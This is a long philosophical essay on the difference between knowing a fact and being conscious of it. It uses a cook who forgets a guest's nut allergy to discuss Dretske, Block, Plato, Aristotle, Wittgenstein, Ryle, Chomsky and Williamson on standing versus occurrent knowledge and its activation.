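# Being conscious of a fact and merely knowing it

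## Knowing, being aware and being conscious: the distinctions needed

A person knows many facts but has few of them in mind at any one time. Someone can know a fact for decades, and still knows it while asleep. Being conscious of a fact seems to be a narrower condition, in which the fact is present to the person now. Philosophers disagree about what this presence consists in. They also disagree about where to place a third notion, being aware of a fact, since English speakers use "aware" for either condition. The subject belongs to epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of mind, and some psychological experiments bear on it.

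Suppose a cook has invited a friend to dinner. A week earlier he told her that he is allergic to nuts. She believed him and has not forgotten. If anyone asked her that evening whether he could eat nuts, she would say no at once. But nobody asks, and she is busy with a sauce. The allergy does not cross her mind, and she scatters almonds over the dish.

The guest's sister, who is angry, says that the cook was aware of his allergy, because he had told her about it and she had not forgotten. The cook says that she was not aware of it, because if it had been on her mind she would have left the almonds in the jar. Both remarks sound true. In *Awareness*, the epistemologist Paul Silva points out that people use "aware that" all the time to criticise one another and to excuse themselves, and that they mean it literally. The sister's criticism is of this ordinary kind. The cook's excuse is a little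 unusual, because people who say "I wasn't aware that it would hurt you" normally mean that they never knew, whereas the cook did know and is saying that the allergy was not on her mind at the time.

Here, a fact is what a true statement expresses. A verb or a state is factive if it can apply only when its content is true. "Know" and "aware that" are factive, but "believe" is not. Suppose the guest had invented his allergy to avoid eating the cook's almond cake. The cook would have believed that he was allergic, but she would not have known it or been aware of it. A true belief is not enough for knowledge or awareness. Silva imagines a pill that randomly produces the belief that a clown has just stumbled into a tree near your home. Even if a clown had done so, you would not know it or be aware of it, because your belief would be true only by luck.

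Standing knowledge or belief, which many authors call "dispositional", is what a person has whether or not she is thinking of it. An occurrent state or episode is one that is going on now, such as a thought or a judgement. The cook had standing knowledge of the allergy all week, even while asleep, but at the stove she had no occurrent thought of it. The sister applies "aware" to the standing condition, while the cook reserves it for the occurrent one. The two terms clarify this disagreement but don't settle which use is right.

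### Awareness of things and awareness of facts

"Aware of" also takes objects that are not facts. In "Conscious Experience" (1993, reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002), the American philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished awareness of things from awareness of facts. By a "thing" he means a particular object, event or condition. He once saw an armadillo on a Texas road before he knew what armadillos were. He was aware of the animal, which is why he swerved, but he was not aware that it was an armadillo. Similarly, a cat and a cook can both smell burning toast, but only the cook is aware that the toast is burning.

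To be aware that something is burning toast, a person must have the concepts of toast and of burning and apply them to what she smells. The cat has neither concept but still smells the toast. Dretske holds that, for any property, it is possible to be aware of a thing that has it without being aware that the thing has it. A person may see each of the 27 speckles on a hen and still not be aware that there are 27, because she has not counted them. Dretske's *The Epistemology of Pain* extends the point to sensations. A chicken in pain is aware of its pain in the sense that it feels it, but it probably has no concept of pain and so is not aware that it is in pain.

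This distinction is easy to miss in the cook's case because "She was aware of the allergy" has the same form as "he was aware of the armadillo". But Dretske observes that nouns like "the problem" or "the difference", when they follow a verb of perception or awareness, usually stand in for a clause beginning with "that". If the problem is the clogged drain, you can stare at the drain and remain unaware of the problem until you see that it is clogged. "The allergy" also stands in for such a clause here. The guest may be aware of his allergy as a thing when his throat swells, but the cook has never perceived any part of it, so any awareness she has is awareness that he is allergic.

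She may also be looking straight at the guest and the almonds, but a person can see two things plainly and still miss the fact that connects them. In *What We See*, Dretske describes a gardener and a novice who look at the same daffodil from the same angle and in the same light. The gardener sees that it is a daffodil and the novice does not, yet Dretske holds that their experiences are exactly alike. If he is right, how things look to a person is a poor guide to which facts she is aware of.

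In their teaching handout *Dretske on introspection*, Byrne and Paul (2015) ask whether experiencing a stick as bent is already a relation to something fact-like. This is a fair objection to the idea that the senses present objects and only thought represents facts about them. The armadillo example still holds, because it requires only that someone can see an animal without knowing what kind it is.

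Dretske treats awareness of a fact as a kind of belief, but he says that he does so for convenience and that the weaker claim that such awareness involves having and using concepts would be enough. "Using" fits perception better than memory. Someone who smells that the toast is burning is applying a concept at that moment, while the cook, asleep the night before the dinner, has the concept of an allergy but isn't using it.

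### Being conscious, being conscious of something, and conscious states

"Conscious" has several uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "x is conscious", which can mean that a person or animal is awake, from "x is conscious of y", which needs an object. Both uses describe the whole creature, but philosophers also call particular mental states conscious, such as a pain or a perception. The cook is conscious in the first sense all evening. She is also conscious of the sauce, and her perception of it is a conscious state.

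Dretske connects the three uses: anyone who is conscious of a thing or a fact is a conscious being and is also in a conscious state of some sort. Poison ivy illustrates the second requirement. The plant can cause a change inside a person without making her conscious of the plant, because the change is not a conscious state. "Conscious Experience" also treats "aware" and "conscious" as synonyms, so on his view nobody in dreamless sleep is aware of any fact. The sister's usage conflicts with this, since she would say the cook was aware of the allergy all week, including at night. The conflict arises partly because Dretske was writing mainly about perception, and people do not perceive much in dreamless sleep. But he also applies the principle to awareness that one's cheque-book does not balance, which is the sort of fact a person can retain for days.

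Philosophers also disagree about what makes a mental state conscious. Some, including David Rosenthal, hold that a state is conscious when the person has a thought that she is in it. Dretske rejects this view and holds that a perception or belief is conscious because it makes the person conscious of something else, usually something in the world. He discusses David Armstrong's example of a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" after hours on the road at night and realises that he has been driving without any awareness of what he was doing. Dretske replies that the driver lacked awareness of his own mind, but must have been aware that the road curved left, or he would not have steered left.

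The driver acted correctly on facts that he did not notice himself taking in, while the cook failed to act on a fact that she could have stated in a second. So the cook lacked more than a thought about her own mental states, because the driver lacked that too and still stayed on the road.

Ned Block (1994) draws a different distinction in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee or has a headache. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if being in it makes its content ready for use as a premise in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He does not require the control of speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

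To show that these are two concepts, Block describes cases in which a person has one kind of consciousness without the other. He starts with blindsight patients, who have damage to the primary visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Some of them can still "guess" reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block takes them to lack both kinds of consciousness of the line, since they cannot reason from what they guess until they have heard themselves guess it. He then imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the information pops into his thoughts and he knows that there is an X on his blind side without any visual experience of it. This patient would have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. The reverse case is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside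 for some time. On Block's account, she experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

The two cases establish that a claim about one kind does not automatically apply to the other, but neither proves that one kind ever occurs without the other. Block himself says that the self-prompting patient apparently does not exist, and the drill case rests on introspection, which he considers a starting point on such matters rather than the final authority.

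The cook at the stove had no experience of thinking about the allergy, so she was not phenomenally conscious of it. Whether she was access-conscious of it depends on how one reads "ready for use". On a loose reading, anything that a simple question would bring back is ready for use, and then most of what a person knows is access-conscious all the time. Block's explanation favours a stricter reading, since he says that a content becomes access-conscious when a representation of it reaches the system in charge of reasoning and action. On that reading, the cook's knowledge was retrievable but not access-conscious. The lack of access also seems to be what mattered for the guest, since a thought of the allergy with no feel to it would still have protected him if it had stopped her.

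### "Aware of" and "conscious of"

Silva compares the English expressions "aware of" and "conscious of", starting with what they share. Both take particulars, properties, events, propositions and facts as objects. Both come in degrees. For example, many people are very aware that the climate is changing but only somewhat aware of how serious the effects will be. Both require their object to exist, so nobody can be aware or conscious of a cat in the room if there is no cat. When the object is a fact, this requirement is the factivity already described. Anyone who is conscious of something is also aware of it.

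Silva denies the converse, and his five reasons for distinguishing awareness from consciousness are of unequal weight. He gives the least weight to the observation that "the patient is conscious" is complete as it stands, whereas "Jack is aware" sounds incomplete without an object. Another reason is that "perceptually aware of the fact that he arrived" is good English while "perceptually conscious of the fact" is odd. That judgment depends on how the phrases sound to a given speaker, and Dretske wrote about perceptual consciousness of facts without apparent discomfort. A third reason is that "consciously aware" makes sense and adds something to "aware", but "consciously conscious" does not. Dretske calls "consciously aware" redundant, but only because he chose to use the two words as synonyms, so his remark doesn't count against Silva here.

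Sleep gives a better argument for distinguishing being aware from being conscious. A person who has eaten toasted halloumi is aware of what it is like to eat it because she remembers. She keeps this awareness when she falls asleep, but she cannot be conscious of what it is like while she is unconscious.

The reason that matters most for the cook is attention. Silva finds it strained to call someone conscious of a fact to which she is directing no attention whatever, but he finds nothing strained in calling her aware of it. Anyone who has learnt the multiplication tables and not forgotten them is aware that 5 × 5 = 25, and was aware of it before reading this sentence. Since he also holds that knowing a fact entails being aware of it, his verdict on the dinner is clear enough. The cook knew of the allergy, so she was aware of it, and she was not conscious of it. Awareness comes out as the widest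 of the three conditions. (He thinks it wider than knowledge as well, since he argues that a person can be aware of a fact without believing it.)

The argument from attention shows that "aware" has a use that requires no attention, but not that this is its only use. The cook's own excuse is evidence of another, because people do say "I wasn't aware of it while I was cooking", and others understand them. Silva could reply that the cook is speaking loosely and means "consciously aware". That may be so, but the reply needs a reason for treating her remark as loose and the sister's as strict. For "conscious of", the evidence more clearly favors a use that requires attention, since saying that the cook was conscious of the allergy all week would suggest that it had been troubling her.

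Philosophers use these words differently. Block calls "conscious" and "aware" more or less synonymous. He describes the person in the drill case as aware of the noise all morning but "consciously aware" of it only at noon. He concedes that if ordinary speakers distinguish the two words at all, they do so in the opposite way.

Even undisputed evidence that two expressions differ in meaning refutes only the claim that they are synonyms. Dretske never made that claim about ordinary English. He knew of Alan White's earlier study of how the two words differ, and he replied that no useful theory of consciousness should even try to capture all such nuances. Expressions with different meanings can also describe the same mental condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists many concepts of consciousness and warns that they may pick out different aspects of a single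 phenomenon.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and treat two things as one because they share a word. Block recalls that the Florentine experimenters of the seventeenth century had one word for both heat and temperature. One heat source came out hotter when they tested which could melt paraffin, and another came out hotter when they tested which melted more ice in a given time. A survey of how Florentines used the word would not have separated the two quantities.

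How people use a word counts for more when the question is what they hold one another accountable for. What the sister accuses the cook of depends on what she means by "aware". Whether the cook was in one mental state or two that evening is a separate question, which requires arguments about minds as well as words.

Three questions about the cook remain. She knew about the allergy, but her knowledge didn't affect what she did. What would have had to happen for it to do so or, in the usual term, what activates stored knowledge? Is the sister right that one can be aware of a fact while nothing in one's mind concerns it, or must awareness be occurrent? If the allergy had come to mind as the cook reached for the jar, could she have been aware of it while doubting it, or would she have had to affirm it, that is, take it to be so?

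## What it is to possess knowledge without using it

While the cook stirred her sauce, she knew whether the guest could eat nuts and could have answered if asked. A stranger at the same stove could not have, yet the same things could have been going on in both their minds as they stirred. Philosophers have described such knowledge as a possession, an ability or a state of mind. The choice affects how being conscious of a fact relates to knowing it.

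### Plato's aviary and Aristotle's three knowers

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is, Socrates distinguishes possessing knowledge from having it. A man who has bought a cloak but isn't wearing it possesses the cloak but doesn't, in this sense, have it. Socrates then compares the mind to an aviary that is empty in childhood. When a person learns something, he catches a bird and shuts it inside. From then on he possesses the bird, but he has it in his hand only when he goes in and catches it again.

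Socrates applies the picture of the aviary to a puzzle about an arithmetician who knows all the numbers but still counts things. Counting looks like trying to find out a number, yet it would be odd to say either that he does not know the number or that he is learning from himself what he already knows. In the aviary picture, he is hunting among his own birds for knowledge he already possesses.

Socrates runs into difficulty when he uses the aviary to explain mistakes. He suggests that a man who takes eleven to be twelve has reached for his knowledge of eleven and caught his knowledge of twelve, like someone who grabs a ringdove instead of a pigeon. The man still possesses both birds, so nobody has to say that he fails to know what he knows. But he is then wrong because of a piece of knowledge, which Socrates finds absurd. Theaetetus proposes that pieces of ignorance fly about among the pieces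 of knowledge, and that the man sometimes catches a piece of ignorance instead. Socrates answers that the man would then take the ignorance for knowledge, which is the same sort of confusion they set out to explain. A second aviary, holding his knowledge of which birds are which, would not help, because he could catch the wrong bird there too, and a third would have the same problem.

This difficulty undermines the assumption that getting hold of a piece of knowledge is enough to get things right, but not the distinction between possessing and having knowledge. The person must also recognise what he has got hold of and apply it to the matter in front of him. The cook might have remembered that somebody at the table could not eat nuts, but thought it was the man in the next chair, and still served the almonds to her friend.

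The aviary is also a poor model of knowledge that covers indefinitely many cases. In *To Mind via Syntax*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny discusses the ability to name the natural numbers, quoting a 1629 letter in which Descartes remarks that a person can learn in a day to name all of the infinitely many numbers. Most people have never seen the phrase "one million, nine hundred and thirty eight thousand, two hundred and nine", but they can tell that it is a proper name of a number and that a scrambled version is not. No aviary could hold a bird for each such name. Knowledge of the allergy is easier to picture as a single bird, but even that one fact prepares the cook for an open-ended range of actions, such as answering a question, choosing a dessert or ruling out marzipan.

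Aristotle, in *On the Soul* (*De anima*), keeps Plato's distinction but drops the comparison with birds. He says that people count as knowers in three senses, and his example is grammar, which here includes knowing one's letters. Someone who has never studied is a knower only in the sense that humans can learn. Someone who has studied is a knower because he can use his knowledge at will if nothing external prevents him. Someone who is now recognising a particular letter as an A is a knower in the fullest sense.

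The Aristotle scholar John Bowin distinguishes two kinds of change between these conditions, one from being able to know to knowing and the other from knowing to contemplating. Aristotle describes learning as an alteration in which a person repeatedly changes from one state to its opposite under instruction. Using what one has learnt involves no such alteration, and he says that it should not be called teaching. This gives a simple answer to Plato's puzzle, since the arithmetician who counts is not learning anything from himself. Aristotle also treats possessed knowledge, like the act of knowing, as a kind of actuality. The cook had therefore achieved something that the stranger at the stove had not, although she had only a potential compared with someone thinking about the allergy.

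The words "at will" need some care. The cook could have thought of the allergy if she had wished to, but in order to wish to think of the allergy she would already have had to be thinking of it. Plato's bird-keeper, who catches whichever bird he pleases, has the same problem. People do sometimes search their memory on purpose, as when a host asks herself who can't eat what. But a great deal comes to mind without anyone's choosing it, and here Aristotle's account of the three knowers tells us what the cook was capable of without telling us what would have set the capacity to work. (He returns to the matter when he discusses people who act against what they know.)

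### Wittgenstein's questions about when a person knows

Ludwig Wittgenstein approached standing knowledge by asking when a person has it. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who learns to continue series of numbers. An objector insists that the pupil's understanding must be a state from which the correct use arises, and that writing the right numbers up to some point only applies it. The objector adds that he knows how a rule applies apart from remembering past applications, since the series is infinite and he has written out only part of it. Wittgenstein asks whether he knows this day and night or only while he is thinking of the rule, and whether it is like knowing the alphabet and the multiplication table (§148).

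In a note to the same passage, Wittgenstein asks when a person can play chess. If she can play only while making a move, then it seems she must be capable of the whole of chess during each move. He remarks how odd it is that being able to play should take so short a time when a game takes so much longer. The questions sound silly because they treat an ability as an episode with a length. In a companion note, he compares understanding a word with being in pain. A person can have been in pain uninterruptedly since yesterday. She can also have understood a word since yesterday, but it sounds strange to say she has understood it uninterruptedly, and "When did you stop understanding that word?" is a very different question from "When did your pains get less?"

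Wittgenstein came back to this in later notes. *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena* (Mole, 2018) collects remarks from *Zettel*, which was published after his death. In one, Wittgenstein imagines people timing an impression with a stopwatch, and says that nobody could time knowledge, ability or understanding in that way. In another, he says that spot checks cannot establish whether a disposition is still going on, and that this distinguishes dispositions from all states of consciousness. His clearest statement is in the second volume of *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* (§45), where he provisionally classes knowing, believing and understanding as dispositions because neither a break in consciousness nor a shift of attention interrupts them. An interruption of belief would be a time when the person did not believe, and a person who takes a nap still believes.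 He adds in brackets that this is the difference between "knowing" and "being aware of", so his English translators use "aware" as the cook does, not as the guest's sister does.

Wittgenstein distrusted theories in philosophy and did not set his remarks out as a proof. But they suggest an argument:

1. A person can time an activity or a state of consciousness, and can check at a given moment whether it is still going on. Sleep or a shift of attention interrupts it.
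2. Neither sleep nor a shift of attention interrupts knowing.
3. So knowing is neither an activity nor a state of consciousness.
4. Questions about when, and for how long, a person knows something behave like questions about when, and for how long, she can do something.
5. So the grammar of "know", meaning the way people use the word, is close to the grammar of "can".

Premise 1 is too strong. A novelist who has been writing a book since March does not stop being engaged in that activity each time she goes to bed, so something can last through sleep and still be an activity. The argument can survive this, because the novelist cannot have been writing a book since March without doing some writing, whereas the cook could have known of the allergy for thirty years without thinking of it once since the day she learnt it. Attention is also an unreliable test, and dreamless sleep is a better one.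 If Block is right that a person can experience the noise of a drill all morning while attending only to a conversation, then some states of consciousness outlast a shift of attention.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, since anyone who denied it would have to say that the cook lost her knowledge every night and regained it every morning without any evidence. Knowledge can still have a duration. Mole gives the example of a woman who knew a telephone number from the time she looked it up until an announcement of the lottery numbers made her forget it. Knowledge can also be spot-checked, as when a teacher asks a pupil at noon what seven eights are. But while a person can listen to a sound and notice when it stops, she can check whether she still knows something only by using that knowledge, so testing the cook during dinner would have reminded her.

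The stopwatch test is weaker than the sleep test, because things can be hard to time for quite different reasons. Love is hard to time because it takes a course over time, and its first hour does not yet contain all that is essential to it. Mole points out that nobody can start a watch at the moment of the winning goal in a football match, because which goal wins the match depends on what happens afterwards. Whether the cook knows about the allergy also depends on something beyond her, since the guest must really have one. Knowledge might therefore be hard to time because of this dependence, rather than because it is a disposition.

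Step 3 follows once premise 1 is repaired, but it covers less than it may seem to. Owning a cloak, being married and being immune to measles are all states that continue through sleep, though they are not states of consciousness. In §149 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers one candidate of this kind, a state of some mental apparatus (perhaps the brain) that explains how a person recites the alphabet. He objects that there would then have to be two separate ways of telling whether someone was in that state, by examining how the apparatus is built and by looking at what the person does. In practice we use only what people say and do.

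Kenny later made this point more exact by distinguishing an ability from its exercise and from its vehicle, which is whatever in a thing gives it the ability. Whisky has the power to intoxicate people. It exercises this power when someone gets drunk on it, and the vehicle of the power is the alcohol. It makes sense to measure out the alcohol but not the power. Kenny thought philosophers repeatedly confuse abilities with their exercise or their vehicles. Hume, who called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous, reduced abilities to their exercise, and Descartes reduced them to their vehicles.

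In these terms, Wittgenstein is warning in §149 against identifying knowledge with its vehicle. I can know that the cook knows about the allergy without knowing anything about her brain, but this doesn't show that her knowing isn't a state. People could tell that sugar was soluble long before they knew anything of its molecular structure, and discovering a second way to tell gave them no reason to stop calling solubility a property of the sugar. Wittgenstein's other warning in the passage is easier to accept. He says that nothing would be more confusing than to use "conscious" and "unconscious" for the contrast between a state of consciousness and a disposition. Calling the cook's knowledge "unconscious" makes it sound like a thought going on out of sight, but she can know about the allergy without having any such thought, just as a swimmer asleep in bed can still know how to swim without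 swimming unconsciously.

"Know" can also be used to mark a moment, as Wittgenstein acknowledges at §151. One man writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, looking for the rule, calls out "Now I can go on!" He may have tried formulas until he hit on n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply thought "That's easy!" and continued. None of these events is the understanding itself. The formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it, and someone else could go on correctly without it. Wittgenstein concludes that the circumstances in which the experience occurs, presumably including the man's having learnt algebra, entitle us to say that he now understands. This fits step 5 well, because an ability can begin at a moment without being a momentary event.

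### Knowledge as an ability to be guided by facts

Anyone who compares knowing to being able to do something has to say what the knower can do. A person exercises the ability to play chess by playing chess, but there is no one thing she does to exercise her knowledge that a guest is allergic.

Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Mind* (1949), made this part of his view. *Knowledge as a Capacity* (Longworth 2025) explains that Ryle calls "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. Both describe what a person is apt to do, but only "know" implies that she can get things right. A child who announces times at random can't tell the time, even if he is sometimes correct, until his reports regularly agree with the clock. Someone who merely believes something will get things right if the belief happens to be true, whereas someone who knows it gets things right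 because she knows it. Ryle also thought that the capacity shows itself in many kinds of action, and he mocked philosophers who postulate a special act of knowing and then hide it in the agent's "secret grotto".

John Hyman has proposed an account of what unifies the many abilities in which knowledge shows itself. On his view, to know a fact is to be able to be guided by it, that is, to act, think or feel as one does for the reason that it is so. Longworth illustrates this connection between knowledge and reasons with a case by Jennifer Hornsby. Edmund keeps to the edge of a frozen pond because a friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend had no idea whether it was thin and just wanted to keep him out of the middle, but the ice happens to be thin. Edmund has a true belief and acts on it, but the thinness of the ice is not his reason for keeping to the edge, since it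 has played no part in what he thinks or does. If he had known that the ice was thin, its thinness could have been his reason.

This account fits the dinner quite well. Once the cook had learnt that her guest was allergic, she was able to leave out the almonds for that reason, which the stranger at the stove could not do. She did not use this ability that evening. As Longworth says, knowing a fact while one acts is not enough for acting in the light of it.

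John Cook Wilson, who taught at Oxford a generation before Ryle, would have agreed that standing knowledge is a capacity but denied that its basic exercise is action. For him, it is a capacity to apprehend a fact, which is roughly to be conscious of it. Apprehending is a factive mental occurrence, and he thought it too basic to be explained in terms of anything else. The view resembles Aristotle's, in which the person who is now using her knowledge knows in the fullest sense. Wittgenstein's argument shows that what the cook retained in her sleep was not an episode, but it leaves open whether there are also episodes of knowing, which standing knowledge makes possible.

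Longworth finds that cases like Edmund's do not decide between the two positions. They support the principle that anyone who acts in the light of a fact knows it. Ryle's view, as Hyman develops it, also requires that a person who knows a fact is able to act in the light of it simply because she knows it. Cook Wilson can say instead that knowledge makes the fact available, and that we then use it through a separate ability to act for reasons. Longworth borrows a comparison with sight from Aristotle. Sight only shows us what is there, yet we could hardly move about without it.

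One consideration favours Cook Wilson's view. Suppose a person knows a name but can't recall it at the moment. She can't act on this knowledge because she can't bring the name to mind, and the reverse explanation does not seem to work. This suggests that bringing a fact to mind comes before acting on it. It is less clear that a person must be conscious of a fact whenever her knowledge of it guides her action.

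Timothy Williamson also objects to Hyman's view, arguing that someone can be able to be guided by a fact without knowing it. A person whose eyes are open can close them and then do something because they are closed, but she does not now know that her eyes are closed, since they aren't. Hyman replies that nobody can be guided by something that is not yet a fact. Longworth thinks this may not be enough, and changes the example so that the fact is already there. It is raining and I have not noticed, but I could easily look out of the window and take an umbrella because it is raining. The natural reply is that I have only the ability to acquire the ability to be guided by that fact, which is the difference between Aristotle's untaught person and his literate one. This seems to me a good reply, although someone still has to say exactly when looking out of the window counts as acquiring an ability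 and when it counts as using one.

### Chomsky's brain-injured speaker

The American linguist Noam Chomsky argues that knowing a language is not the same as being able to use it. On his view, knowledge of a language consists of unconscious knowledge of its rules. Michael Dummett, in *Objections to Chomsky* (London Review of Books), treats this as one of Chomsky's two main theses. In a 1980 thought experiment, quoted in full in *Grammars as objects of knowledge* (Tsohatzidis 2020), an English speaker suffers a brain injury that spares the language centres but prevents him from speaking, understanding or even thinking in English. Later the effects wear off and he speaks English again without any new teaching or exposure. Chomsky says that the man knew English throughout, although for a while he had no capacity to speak or understand it.

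Kenny answers that we can describe the man in the interval as we like, as long as we are clear about what we are doing. If it is natural to say that he still knew English, it is just as natural to say that he still had the ability to speak it but temporarily could not exercise it, since he will speak English again without relearning it. Chomsky replies that Kenny has invented a new concept of ability, given it all the properties of knowledge, and then said that knowledge is an ability. In the normal sense of the word, Chomsky says, the man lost his ability.

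Tsohatzidis defends Kenny with the case of sleep. Footballers, conductors, swimmers and dancers can't exercise their skills while asleep. If an ability existed only when its owner could exercise it, they would lose their skills every night and recover them instantly every morning, even though the skills took years of training to acquire. The philosopher Annalisa Coliva makes the same point with a cyclist who breaks his leg. He can't ride while it is broken, but if he can ride again once it has healed, perhaps after a little practice, he had the ability all along.

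These examples answer the charge that Kenny made his distinction up. English speakers use "can" both for what a person has learnt to do and for what she is able to do now, and a sleeping swimmer can swim only in the first sense. Chomsky makes the better objection that the claim "knowledge is an ability" has little content if its defenders may posit a hidden ability wherever knowledge survives. Kenny's remark about relearning gives the claim some content. If the patient had needed English lessons after he recovered, we would say that he had lost both the ability and the knowledge.

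But suppose two patients have the same injury, and one recovers after a month while the other dies of an infection in the second week. It would be strange to say that only the first knew English in that second week because only he was going to speak it again. Both patients had an undamaged language system, which in Kenny's terms is the vehicle of the ability. So Chomsky is right that we rely on facts about structure here. Kenny can accept this and still say that both men had an ability, which the second would also have exercised if he had lived to recover. In the thought experiment both men keep the ability and its vehicle, so it can't show which of the two is the knowledge.

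Tsohatzidis offers his own thought experiment against Chomsky. A few weeks after birth, a baby with English-speaking parents suffers an injury that prevents any use of language for ten years but allows the brain to grow normally in other respects. The child then dies, never having known English. Tsohatzidis concludes that we cannot attribute knowledge of a language without any reference to behaviour. I find this less convincing than his argument from sleep. Chomsky could reply that the child lacked knowledge of English because, never having understood a word of it, he never formed the mental structures that English speakers have. A test of the issue would need someone who had those structures but had never used the language, and it is much less obvious what we should say about such a person.

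The same dispute could arise over a single fact. Under a general anaesthetic, the cook could not have answered a question about nuts or left them out of a dish, but she still knew about the allergy. On Kenny's account, she kept an ability that the anaesthetic stopped her from exercising.

### Knowing as a state of mind

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson holds that knowing is a state of mind, as believing and hoping are. Unlike them, it is factive, meaning that a person can know only what is true. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are also factive, and in his view each is a specific way of knowing. He agrees that knowing is not a process, and notes that English speakers do not say that someone "is knowing" something.

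Many philosophers object that knowledge can't be wholly a state of mind, because it depends on how things are outside the mind. They argue that the cook would have been in the same state of mind if the guest had invented his allergy, and that her knowledge consisted of that state plus the fact of the allergy. Williamson replies that they are assuming what they need to prove, which is that a state of mind depends only on what is inside the person. Many philosophers already accept that what a person believes can depend partly on her surroundings.

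Williamson also argues that knowledge explains some actions better than true belief does. A burglar ransacks a house all night, at great risk, because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he only had a true belief that it was there, perhaps based on a false tip, he might have discovered during the night that the tip was false and given up. This is a good reason to take knowledge seriously in explaining what people do, but abilities can explain actions too, so it does not favour Williamson's view over Hyman's.

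Wittgenstein's argument is compatible with Williamson's thesis. Wittgenstein argues that knowing is not a state of consciousness, and Williamson does not say that it is. He denies that a person who knows something is always in a position to know that she knows it. Mole draws a similar lesson from Wittgenstein's questions about timing, arguing that if knowledge depends on outside factors that may not be in place until later, a person may be unable to recognise when it begins. An ability can also be a state. Being able to swim, for example, is a condition that a person is in for years. Williamson and Hyman disagree about whether knowledge explains the ability to be guided by facts. On Hyman's view, to know that the ice is thin just is to be able to be guided by its thinness. The alternative is that a skater has that ability because he knows the ice is thin. Longworth gives the alternative some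 support when he notes that a skater's ignorance plausibly explains why he can't act on the thinness of the ice, whereas his inability to act on it can't explain his ignorance.

### What can be interrupted

Suppose instead that at six o'clock the cook takes down the jar, thinks "He's allergic to nuts", and puts it back. Then the telephone rings, and by the time she hangs up the thought has gone. It makes sense to say that the allergy was on her mind for about a minute. The call interrupted her consciousness of the fact but not her knowledge of it. Given premises 1 and 2, being conscious of a fact and knowing it therefore belong to different categories, whichever account of standing knowledge is correct. Being conscious of the allergy is not a stronger degree of the knowledge the cook had all week, just as playing a game of chess is not a high degree of being able to play.

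That does not settle what being conscious of a fact is. Cook Wilson would say that during this minute the cook was exercising her knowledge, and that this is what knowledge is for. But in Wittgenstein's example of the number series, the formula can come into a man's head without his understanding the series. Similarly, the words "he's allergic to nuts" might run through the cook's head as a line from a play she is learning, and then she need not be conscious of anything about her guest. For the words to amount to consciousness of the fact, she must understand them, take them to be about him, and be able to draw conclusions from them. These are abilities, and they don't begin and end with the minute. So even if being conscious of a fact is an episode, part of what makes it consciousness of that fact may lie outside the episode.

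A person can also use what she knows without being conscious of it. A skater who learnt last week that the ice near the boathouse is thin may steer round it while deep in an argument about politics. If someone asks why she turned, she says "because the ice is thin there", and she is right. The fact guided her, so on Hyman's view she exercised her knowledge of it, even if it never crossed her mind. Cook Wilson would have to say either that she apprehended it for an instant without noticing or that she was not really acting on what she knew. Neither answer is attractive, and the first is hard to check. Aristotle's literate man, by contrast, is conscious of what he knows while he uses it to recognise an A. The cook needed, at a minimum, to be guided by the relevant fact, as the skater was.

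## Why stored knowledge needs activation to have effects

Suppose that the cook has the same friend to dinner on two evenings. On the first she remembers his allergy and puts the jar of almonds back. On the second it does not cross her mind, and she adds them. She could have answered a question about the allergy at any time in between, and she wished him well on both evenings. The two dinners support a short argument:

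1. The cook knew about the allergy on both evenings.
2. On one evening she left the nuts out, and on the other she added them.
3. What was the same on both evenings cannot by itself explain why they turned out differently.
4. So her possession of the knowledge does not by itself explain why she left the nuts out when she did.

Stored knowledge is not enough by itself to produce an action, but it can still be necessary. A match needs oxygen to burn, even though oxygen is also present when the match stays in its box. Similarly, a stranger who knew nothing of the allergy could not have left out the almonds because of it on either evening. The argument shows only that knowledge needs some addition before it affects what a person does, and that addition is usually called "activation."

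The example rules out some rival explanations by stipulation, such as an empty jar or a quarrel between the friends, but it does not show what activation is or whether activation has to be a conscious thought. If memory works partly by chance, the two evenings might even have been exactly alike until the allergy came to mind on only one of them.

### Aristotle and Armstrong on idle knowledge

People often seem to act against what they know to be best, though Socrates denied that anyone does. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle tries to explain how this can happen by distinguishing having knowledge from exercising it. He considers a man who knows that dry food is good for every man, that he himself is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry. To act on this knowledge, the man must also recognise that the food in front of him is of that kind, and he either lacks this last piece of knowledge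 or is not exercising it. Aristotle thinks it would be extraordinary for someone to go wrong while using everything he knows, but not strange if he is leaving part of it unused.

The cook, by contrast, recognised the jar of almonds in front of her but did not use her more general knowledge that nuts are dangerous to this guest. Acting on knowledge often requires several pieces of it together, and if one is inactive, the others don't have their effect.

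Aristotle next considers people who are asleep, mad or drunk, who in a sense have knowledge and in a sense do not. He puts people overcome by anger or sexual desire in the same group. A question would have reminded the cook of the allergy at once, whereas a drunk may have to sober up before he can recall what he knows. Aristotle says that a man in a passion regains his knowledge in the same way as a drunk or a sleeper, and he refers readers to the students of natural science for how this happens.

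Many smokers say, as they light a cigarette, that they know it is bad for them. Aristotle argues that a weak-willed person may state the decisive premise only the way a drunk recites poetry, without using the knowledge it expresses. This is plausible for some smokers, but Aristotle offers no test to distinguish them from smokers who mean what they say and light up regardless. The argument from the two dinners does not need such a test, because it requires only that people sometimes fail to use what they know, whether or not this explains every case of weakness of will.

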